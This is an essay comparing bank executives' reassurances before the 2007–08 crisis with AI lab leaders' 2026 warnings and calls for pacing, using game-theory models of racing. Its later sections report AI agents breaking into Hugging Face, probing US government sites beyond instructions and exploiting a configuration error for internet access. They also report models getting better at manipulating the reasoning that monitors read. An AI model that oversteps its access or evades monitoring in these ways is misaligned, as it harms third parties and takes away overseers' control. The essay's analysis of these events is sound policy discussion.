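HSBC gave one of the first clear warnings from a large bank. In February 2007 it announced that its bad debts would be about $1.8 billion higher than analysts had expected, mostly because of American mortgages. An analyst on the bank's call described it as the first real profit warning in HSBC's history (HSBC's *Trading Update*, 2007). Douglas Flint, the finance director, said HSBC had set money aside for losses on some borrowers who were still paying, because it expected them to fall behind when their interest rates reset. Michael Geoghegan, the chief executive, admitted that the bank's models had too little historical data on adjustable-rate mortgages.

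The cost of insuring subprime bonds soared after HSBC's warning. *Worries over HSBC hit markets* (Larsen, Wighton and Beales, 2007) quotes a trader who described "a very violent bearish reaction". New Century had also issued a warning at about the same time, so HSBC's was not the only cause.

Even HSBC's warning included a version of the claim that the trouble was contained. Geoghegan told analysts on the same call that the American economy was strong and that the trouble was specific to adjustable-rate mortgages. When HSBC's American consumer lender reported its first-quarter results, its chief executive, Brendan McDonagh, said, "we sort of have our arms around the problem." Prince called subprime "ring-fenced" on the same day, according to American Banker's *HSBC Finance*. HSBC's leaders were unusually open about their own losses, but they did not predict a general crisis.

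Dimon's remark about a freeze came nine days after Prince said Citigroup was "still dancing." It shows that the head of a large bank could say publicly that the buyout loan market was in trouble. But his own bank was still in that market. In his letter on 2007, he wrote that mortgages and leveraged finance had caused most of the trading problems in JPMorgan's investment bank, though its results were still better than most competitors'.

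Goldman Sachs, by contrast, changed its position while its public language stayed close to everyone else's. After a meeting on subprime risk in December 2006, Viniar wrote that the firm should be "aggressive distributing things", because the market was probably heading into "even greater distress". In early 2007 its mortgage desk was increasing its bets against subprime securities, according to exhibits published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By March, traders had instructions in an internal e-mail to close those bets and "Get out of everything".

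Viniar told analysts that same month that the difficulty was largely contained. He did not contradict himself, because subprime could get much worse without the trouble spreading to other markets, and he had said "so far". But an investor comparing his call with O'Meara's would have had little idea that Goldman was trying to get out of subprime while Lehman saw opportunities in it. Goldman had good commercial reasons not to announce its plans. Doing so could have lowered the price of what it was selling, and from April it was offering clients a new CDO called Timberwolf.

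AIG had seen some of the danger even earlier. Its executives told analysts that they had stopped guaranteeing CDOs with subprime debt at the end of 2005 because the loans were getting worse, and they presented this decision as a reason for confidence. But AIG kept the guarantees it had already sold, and those were enough to ruin it. Goldman went much further by selling what it already held.

The most famous early warning came from outside the banks. In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers and economists at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks that rarely went wrong but were disastrous when they did. He also argued that it encouraged them to copy one another, because a manager who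 makes the same investments as his peers cannot do much worse than they do. Rajan worried that banks holding some of these risks themselves might not be able to supply cash to the markets in a crisis.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the conference that the paper's premise was misguided, and several others there also criticized it. Rajan had described herding among investors in 2005, two years before the crisis, and he turned out to be largely right. His example shows that a careful economist could see the danger then, and that saying so was unpopular. It is much weaker evidence of what a bank's chief executive could have safely said, because Rajan had no shareholders or overnight lenders to reassure.

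### How hindsight chose the quotations

Most people know these quotations from lists that journalists made after the crash. Newman's list covers only "doomed" chief executives, so it excludes any leader who gave the same assurance and kept his firm out of trouble. The Los Angeles Times chose nominees for the "most infamous pronouncements" of 2008. Such lists can show that leaders of failed firms were reassuring, but not whether they were more reassuring than leaders of firms that survived.

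The lists also contain evidence that executives outside banking talk this way. Newman included Rick Wagoner of General Motors, who said in July 2008 that the carmaker's cash position would remain robust for the rest of the year, but the company ran out of cash by December. Newman also quoted the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who wrote in 1954, in a discussion of the 1929 crash, that "the phrases are the same" whenever markets are in trouble. If executives in most industries and periods say that the fundamentals are sound, then bankers could have sounded alike in 2007 without influencing one another.

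Earnings calls are better evidence than lists, because a company schedules them in advance and has to speak whether the news is good or bad. The finance chiefs of Goldman and Lehman spoke on consecutive days in March 2007, before anyone knew which firm would fail, and both used the word "contained". Goldman later profited from the collapse in mortgages and Lehman went bankrupt, but their choice of words would not have helped an investor tell them apart. Two calls are far too few to establish a pattern across the industry.

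A proper test for herding would cover every large bank's calls, shareholder letters and annual-report risk sections from 2005 to 2008, including those of the banks that did well. Researchers could use word counts from each document to measure how similar each pair of banks' language was. If the similarity increased as the crisis approached, the banks' language was converging, but that alone would not prove herding, since every bank was reading the same reports on mortgage defaults. The researchers would also need to compare each bank's language with its holdings. If banks with large CDO positions and banks with none used equally calm language about their own exposure, their actual exposure would be unlikely to explain the similarity.

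The internal documents are also a biased sample. Investigators mostly sought e-mails from firms that had collapsed or drawn complaints, and picked out the most damaging ones. At Goldman, Merrill and AIG, some people were gloomier in private than their leaders sounded in public. Staff at many banks that nobody investigated may have written similar e-mails, or they may have been as calm in private as their leaders were on the calls.

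## What AI leaders say about catastrophe

In September 2026 some of the gloomiest remarks about AI appeared publicly, on OpenAI's website and in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, whereas the gloomiest remarks about mortgages in 2007 stayed in private e-mails until investigators published them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, had already signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By late 2026 several leaders were asking for AI development to slow down.

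Amodei says he changed his own mind in the few months before September. He had already written in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. But he also warned against "doomerism", meaning thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

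### September 2026, in order

The sequence began on 3 September, when OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Moments before Brockman spoke, the company had admitted that it was less and less able to control or even monitor its systems, according to the Reuters reporters Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026), in *Ten days that changed the course of AI*. It still released Astra immediately.

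In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that he expected AI systems to drive more and more of their own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and thought nobody was prepared for the consequences. Part of his worry was that OpenAI's main way of checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, was becoming less effective. He said newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to act on human values.) According to Fortune (2026), a companion post from OpenAI reported that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began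 counting in January 2025.

Two days after Pachocki's post, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Within two days, 100 million people had seen his posts, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

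Anthropic's staff did not immediately contradict Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, Axios reported. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed with him, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

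*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI across the industry since roughly the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

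He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors already have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
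- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, and he said plainly that pacing did not mean halting.

Altman answered the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He also promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also trains models, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

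Such quick agreement has simpler explanations than herding. The leaders had all read about the same break-in, so they had common information. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. The three largest labs had also been holding private talks for weeks, including about a permanent safety body, according to the Chinese report *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (Huxiu, 2026). Those talks could have let them agree in an afternoon without copying one another.

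Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, did not join them. On 15 September, he spoke at Dreamforce, a business conference in San Francisco where Amodei had spoken earlier that day. He advised, "Run as fast as you can," and said, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Later that week, he told CBS that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), and he put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

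Amodei has since become more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who warns and who dismisses

These leaders fall into at least two groups. Amodei, Altman, Pachocki, Hassabis and Musk say the danger is serious but keep building AI. Huang says there is no such danger and that everyone should build faster. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is close to the first group. *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he welcomed deliberate pacing but warned that the benefits must not end up with a handful of companies.

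Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, belongs there too. In a November 2025 essay he argued for a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and under human control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is harder to place. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but he wrote mostly about what the technology could do for individual users. Reuters did not name him among the five chief executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026.

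Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, divides the speakers by business, with AI companies calling for deceleration and hardware giants rejecting the talk of danger. Their financial incentives fit this division. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race to build AI, and Huang expected the company to grow by another 70 percent in the next year. Parekh noted that on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, an index of semiconductor shares fell by almost 6 percent, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which buy the chips, each rose by 2 percent or more. Investors evidently thought a slowdown would hurt chip sellers and help some of the buyers.

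A slowdown might also suit the labs. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. According to Huxiu, Amodei said at Dreamforce that businesses had captured only 5 to 10 percent of the value they could get from AI even if the models stopped improving. A company that believes this can expect years of sales from models it has already built, and would lose less from a slower race than a chipmaker would.

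Still, the evidence that type of business predicts a leader's view of the danger is limited. Only one chief executive in this group clearly dismisses it, which is too few to establish a rule about hardware companies. Musk rents out data centers, so he profits from a building boom much as Huang does, but he endorsed the slowdown. Yann LeCun used to lead AI research at Meta, which trains its own models, and he thinks everyone should make fun of Amodei's warnings.

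The effect of business type is also hard to separate from other causes. People at the labs see misbehaving models before outsiders do, so they may warn because they know more. Some were already worried when they entered the field, so their beliefs may have shaped their choice of business rather than the other way round.

Huang's position is also less absolute than his slogans. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). At Dreamforce he said that a company unsure of its system should fix it before releasing it. He treats safety as a product-quality problem that each company can handle by itself. That view is reasonable for a faulty product that its maker can recall, but it fits badly with the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing, before any release.

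### Compared with Prince and O'Neal

The table sets four AI leaders beside two of the bankers, Charles Prince of Citigroup and Stanley O'Neal of Merrill Lynch.

| Leader | Admits the danger? | Keeps going? | Says no firm can stop alone? | Asks outsiders to act? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Prince, Citigroup | In part: the boom would end, but not because of subprime | Yes | Yes, privately in 2007 and publicly in 2010 | Yes, at a private dinner | Time; Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |
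| Stanley O'Neal, Merrill Lynch | No | Yes | No known remark | No known remark | Newman |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In part: OpenAI would hold back alone if needed, but that is not enough | Yes: auditors, governments and international bodies | Pachocki |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but more slowly | In part: Anthropic acts alone on evaluators, but limits on speed need coordination | Yes: a law and diplomacy | Amodei |
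| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No: he calls it dangerous to slow down only if rivals do | Yes: a law on outside assessors | Huxiu; Parekh |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | Yes | No: a company can hold back an unsafe product | No | Stanciuc; Dina |

The leaders who warn resemble Prince much more than O'Neal, and Pachocki comes closest. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research toward self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". In the next paragraph he stressed that he did not think greatly speeding up this research was the right collective choice. Prince reasoned the same way about buyout loans. He thought each bank had to make them, though the banks together would have been better off making fewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, blames competitive pressure for the direction of OpenAI's research. Pachocki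 says the company could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes self-improvement and automated safety research.

Altman fits the pattern least well. He has asked for a law, but at Dreamforce he rejected the idea that a company may wait for its rivals before slowing down. Prince's whole defense relied on that idea. If Altman meant what he said, he has given up that defense. OpenAI's pauses in training are some evidence that he meant it.

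Unlike Prince, who pleaded with officials in private, the AI leaders have published their pleas. Pachocki and Amodei also describe the danger in what their own companies make, whereas Prince failed to see the danger in Citigroup's mortgage holdings. They are therefore more candid than Prince was, and their decision to continue is harder to explain as a mistake.

AI leaders say they continue developing AI because doing so makes the world safer, a claim Prince never made about Citigroup's loans. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defense against other AI. Amodei argues that a careful company in the lead can influence its rivals to adopt better practices. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the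 practice. He also thinks developers' choices change the odds of catastrophe, so it is wrong to picture AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

This argument may be correct, but it is also convenient, since it can justify building at almost any level of danger. Anyone who makes it should therefore say when they would stop. Amodei does so in the November essay, writing that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". But outsiders cannot check what a company believes. Anthropic had earlier dropped a written pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

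### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many critics take the warnings for salesmanship, and so think the comparison with a worried banker is too kind to AI leaders. A banker who called his own securities dangerous would have lowered their price, but an AI leader who calls a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which helps sell it. Investors seemed to agree in September. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that talk of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish".

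Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against mortgages before 2008, called the united front "self-serving". He argued that warnings of danger work as hype before a company goes public, and that a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening, according to Slashdot. Huang made a similar charge about the alarm over cyberattacks, describing it as creating demand by creating a problem.

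Other critics think the leaders want rules that favor their own companies. Suppose a law requires tests that cost $50 million for each new model. A company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to close, and a group that gives its models away would have no sales to pay for the tests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic, Berkowitz reported. In November, a week after Anthropic's record-setting share sale, Wilcox (2026) made the same accusation in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*.

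Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the harm worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why its chief executive should set the pace. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich.

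The usual reply to the charge that AI leaders warn of catastrophe for commercial reasons is that their worry is older than their companies. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Neither man had a model to sell at the time. LeCun mocks Amodei for already calling a model too dangerous to release in 2019. That suggests Amodei can be wrong about danger, but also that he did not invent the worry for a share sale seven years later.

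Coxon's resignation is even better evidence, because a researcher who quits no longer has a product to sell. He was junior, and had been at Anthropic for only four months according to *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026). But Hubinger is senior, and admitting that Anthropic has no plan for a superintelligence would be a strange way to advertise the company. Even Howell (2026), who is hostile to the industry in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, finds it odd that companies preparing to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations would disparage their own product. He takes it as a sign of desperation.

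The marketing charge therefore does little to explain what the leaders believe, but it explains what they ask for much better, since a sincere person can still prefer the remedy that suits his company. Some of Anthropic's requests would help it and others could hurt it. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But letting evaluators publish what they find inside Anthropic could embarrass it, and a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would constrain the leading company first.

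Lobbying is another way to check whether AI leaders are sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. A week later, OpenAI backed a plan in Congress to put outside assessors in the big labs, the first federal mandate it had ever supported, according to Parekh. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may prefer one federal rule to many state ones. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said the reason to accept the burden of more safety work was to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. A company could want that confidence whether or not it feared extinction.

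### A bubble or a catastrophe

Writers who compare AI companies with the banks of 2008 are often warning of financial trouble, not extinction. Howell says the banks won a rescue by arguing that they were too big to fail, and that the AI industry is now "playing the same card". He expects the business model to collapse and the public to pay the bill. Burry also thinks the trouble is financial. He denies that today's language models are AGI, so he sees nothing meaningful to slow down.

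Galloway comes closer to the catastrophe comparison when he writes that a few companies are taking enormous gains while passing the risks to the public. That is also a common complaint about the banks, but Galloway's own comparison is to the atomic bomb. At a lunch in New York in December 2025, someone asked Altman whether he felt like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's development, and Altman said he felt the weight of responsibility. Amodei does refer to banking, but as a precedent for putting supervisors inside companies.

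Prince's line about dancing can describe either an AI bubble or an AI catastrophe. In a bubble, the music is investors' money, and it stops when AI earns too little to justify the spending, while a catastrophe happens when AI becomes too capable for anyone to control. A chief executive who borrows heavily to build something he fears could be dancing in both senses. But evidence that AI companies are overspending is not evidence that their models are dangerous, and a crash soon might even delay the models that Amodei and Pachocki are worried about.

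## Competition: why no firm stops alone

Prince's claim that no bank could leave buyout lending by itself depends on how banks won that business. A private equity firm could ask several large banks for a loan and take the best offer. The fee for arranging a loan rises with its complexity and risk, according to S&P Global's *2014 US Loan Primer*, so loans to heavily indebted companies are the most profitable to arrange.

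A bank that insisted on stricter terms than its rivals risked losing the fees on a deal and on the client's later deals. Its bankers could then leave for a firm that was still lending. If it relaxed its terms to win the client back, its rivals could relax theirs too. Once they had all done so, they were all making weaker loans and none was better placed to win the next deal.

### How lenders gave up their protections

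Lenders protect themselves with covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in the loan contract. For example, a company might promise to keep its debt below six times its yearly earnings. If it breaks the promise, the lender can demand its money back, but usually uses that power to renegotiate. A covenant-lite loan leaves out promises about financial performance, so the lender may be able to do little until the borrower misses a payment.

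Covenant-lite loans were common in North America in 2006 and 2007, according to *Private equity and leveraged finance markets* (2008), a report by central bankers on the Committee on the Global Financial System. Some loans also let borrowers pay interest by taking on more debt, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted. Until mid-2007, buyout debt grew relative to the acquired companies' earnings, while lenders accepted less extra interest for the risk.

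The market grew quickly on these terms. The total of leveraged loans and junk bonds (bonds from similarly risky companies) tripled between 1999 and 2007. The average American buyout rose from $350 million in 2000 to $1.3 billion in 2006. According to Federal Reserve figures, new leveraged loans peaked at about $600 billion in 2007 and then fell steeply.

Rivalry between banks was only part of the cause. Close to half the demand for these loans came from investment vehicles, chiefly collateralized loan obligations, which pooled company loans much as CDOs pooled mortgage bonds. The Committee on the Global Financial System found that the managers of these vehicles were relatively willing to buy covenant-lite loans. As with mortgages, a bank that planned to sell a loan had little reason to fight for protections the buyers did not insist on. Few companies were defaulting at the time, so the protections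 also seemed less necessary.

### Seven banks and one buyout

In April 2007 the private equity firm KKR agreed to buy First Data, an American card payment processor, for $29 billion. American Banker's *Bid Competition Helped Drive First Data Price Up* describes the negotiations, based on First Data's filing. KKR first suggested $30 to $32 a share, but two other firms were bidding, and it ended up paying $34. KKR contacted Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers about the financing on 29 March. First Data's board approved the deal three days later.

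KKR was to put up $7.17 billion, which left about $22 billion to borrow. Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch all signed commitments to finance the debt. About $16 billion of it was covenant-lite, including the largest loan of that kind ever made.

Two of these banks were being careful about mortgages. HSBC had warned investors about its American ones two months earlier, and Goldman was getting out of subprime. Perhaps both had too much to lose by refusing KKR, or perhaps their leaders thought company loans were safe.

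Investors stopped buying such loans that summer. The contracts usually let banks raise the interest rate to attract buyers, but rarely by more than half a percentage point, and the market rate for such loans had risen by as much as several points. KKR spent weeks threatening to hold First Data's banks to their promises. *KKR Knuckles Under* (McIntyre, 2007), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that KKR then seemed willing to accept a covenant on the company's performance, though the banks might still lose as much as $1.3 billion. Electronic Payments International reported that the banks sold $9.4 billion of the loans at a discount of 3 to 4 percent and apparently kept the rest.

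Banks across the industry had promised to finance about $400 billion of leveraged loans and junk bonds by June 2007, and about $230 billion was still unsold at the end of the year. The Committee on the Global Financial System estimated the resulting losses at $20 billion to $25 billion, about a tenth of the roughly $200 billion that banks had reported losing in the turmoil overall. The best evidence that competition trapped the banks therefore comes from a market that caused only a small share of their losses.

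### A game with two banks

A simple game, with invented numbers, makes the trap easier to see. Two banks each decide whether to make risky loans or hold back.

If both banks lend, each earns 10 but has a 20 percent chance of losing 30, so each can expect 10 minus 6, or 4. If both hold back, each earns 5 from safer business. If only one lends, it can charge more and choose its borrowers more carefully. It earns 14 but has a 10 percent chance of losing 30, so it can expect 11, while the other bank earns nothing because its clients have left.

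If a bank's rival lends, the bank gets 4 by lending and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the bank gets 11 by lending and 5 by holding back. Lending is better in both cases, and the same is true for its rival. Both therefore lend and get 4, although each would get 5 if both held back. A private promise to hold back would not help, since each bank would gain by breaking it.

Both banks in this game lend because they face the same payoffs, and each would lend regardless of what it expected the other to do. They are therefore not herding, and neither has misjudged the risk.

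### When the loss falls on everyone

The banks in this game lose money only on their own loans. An AI catastrophe would harm every company, including one that had held back. The AI version of the game therefore has the same earnings and chances of disaster, but the loss, L, falls on both firms whichever one causes it.

If its rival is racing, a firm that also races earns 10 instead of 0 but raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 percent, which adds a tenth of L to its expected loss. Racing is then worthwhile only if L is below 100. If the rival is holding back, a firm that races earns 14 instead of 5 but raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10 percent, so racing is worthwhile only if L is below 90.

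| What the firms do | Banks: each risks its own loss of 30 | Shared loss of 80 | Shared loss of 95 | Shared loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 4 | −6 | −9 | −30 |
| Only this firm races | 11 | 6 | 4.5 | −6 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −8 | −9.5 | −20 |
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the shared loss is below 90, each firm races whatever the other does. At a loss of 80, each expects to lose 6, when each could have gained 5 if both had stopped. This outcome is much worse than the banks', though the reasoning is the same. Between 90 and 100, each firm does best by matching its rival, so two firms that trusted each other could both stop. Above 100, each firm stops even if the other races.

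Fear alone does not make a firm stop. A leader who fears a catastrophe and keeps building must think either that the gains outweigh the added danger or that the company adds very little danger. A firm that gains 10 by racing and raises the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point would race if it stood to lose less than 1,000 in a disaster. If ten such firms would each lose 900, each firm's own racing adds only 9 to its expected loss, so all ten race. Together they create a 10 percent chance of disaster, which gives each firm an expected loss of 90.

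Some leaders believe that their company makes disaster less likely, because it builds defenses or improves its rivals' habits. For them, a larger possible loss is a stronger reason to build, so no loss is large enough to justify stopping. This belief is hard to reconcile with the claim that one company's departure would change nothing. A company with enough influence to make the whole race safer probably also has enough to speed it up.

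L also counts only the loss to the firm that decides. A catastrophe that killed its chief executive could kill billions of other people too. A risk that seems worth taking to the company could therefore be terrible for the public, even if the chief executive has estimated the odds correctly.

### What stepping back cost a bank

Refusing one deal would have cost a bank little. If the seven First Data banks had charged a 2 percent fee on $22 billion and divided it equally, each would have earned about $63 million, less than a thousandth of Citigroup's yearly revenue. An equal share of a $1.3 billion loss would have been about $186 million, so a bank that refused would have saved money.

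But nobody knew that in April 2007, and a bank that had refused similar deals in 2004 would by then have given up three years of fees and perhaps lost the client. The cost of leaving a boom depends mostly on how early a bank leaves, which nobody can tell until the boom ends.

Pressure from shareholders made it harder for a bank to hold back while its rivals expanded. In *The bankers who couldn't stop dancing*, Foley (2010) argued that bank chiefs feared falling behind as much as they wanted bonuses, because investors compared their results with their rivals' every quarter. In Foley's view, Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch moved into mortgage derivatives late, after watching faster rivals profit. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Bear Stearns was similarly "racing to catch up" in commercial property. It and other banks lent $20 billion for the purchase of the Hilton hotel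 chain in July 2007, and the Federal Reserve later took on some of the unsold Hilton loans when it helped rescue Bear Stearns.

Some firms did step back. PIMCO, one of the country's largest CDO managers, announced that it would manage no new CDOs, partly because the mortgages were getting worse. *The Madness*, another chapter of the FCIC's report, quotes PIMCO executive Scott Simon: "we're not going to hurt accounts or damage our reputation for fees." But PIMCO was mainly an investment manager whose clients had reason to value caution, while a bank's private equity clients wanted less caution.

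The UBS rivals that cut their mortgage holdings in 2006 are a closer comparison, as is Citigroup's refusal of the riskiest subprime mortgages. But neither example includes a figure for lost profits or staff, so they provide little evidence about whether leaving buyout lending would have been ruinous.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has tested the claim that no firm can stop alone more directly than any of the banks did. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Some of that work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls.

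On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the amount it monitored, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it.

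OpenAI did this without waiting for its closest rival. Four days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a delay especially awkward.

Prince predicted that staff would leave Citigroup if it pulled back, but OpenAI's pause may have helped it keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Bankers could earn more at a firm that was still making deals, whereas some AI researchers object to the race itself, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September.

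OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite its August pause. Later that month it announced another pause, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

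On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, within a week of the announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

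A leading AI company can therefore stop some of its most important work for a week or two while its rivals carry on, which is more than Prince thought a bank could do in buyout lending. But OpenAI was repairing its own security, and it had strong commercial reasons to do so, because most of the blame falls on OpenAI when its agents break into another company. That harm is closer to a bank's loss on a bad loan than to the shared loss in the game. A firm can more easily pause for a danger that harms it first than give up a lead for months because the whole industry is moving too fast.

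### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened written safety commitments and given competition as a reason. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025 the company added an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards "more protective".

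Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy now has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

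Anthropic also gave a reason that concerns safety more than business. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

This may be right, but it depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Suppose a careful company adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Its careless rival adds 8 points while the careful company sets an example, and 12 points if it leaves. Leaving then raises the total from 10 percent to 12 percent. If losing the example adds only 1 point to the rival's risk, leaving lowers the total to 9 percent. Nobody has measured this influence, and a company that wants to stay in the race is a poor judge of it.

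Exceptions that let a company relax its rules when a competitor does could also work as covenants did. If every company has such an exception, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them without any company breaking a promise. OpenAI's rules allowed but did not require it to follow a careless rival, and in August 2026 it instead tightened its safeguards while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

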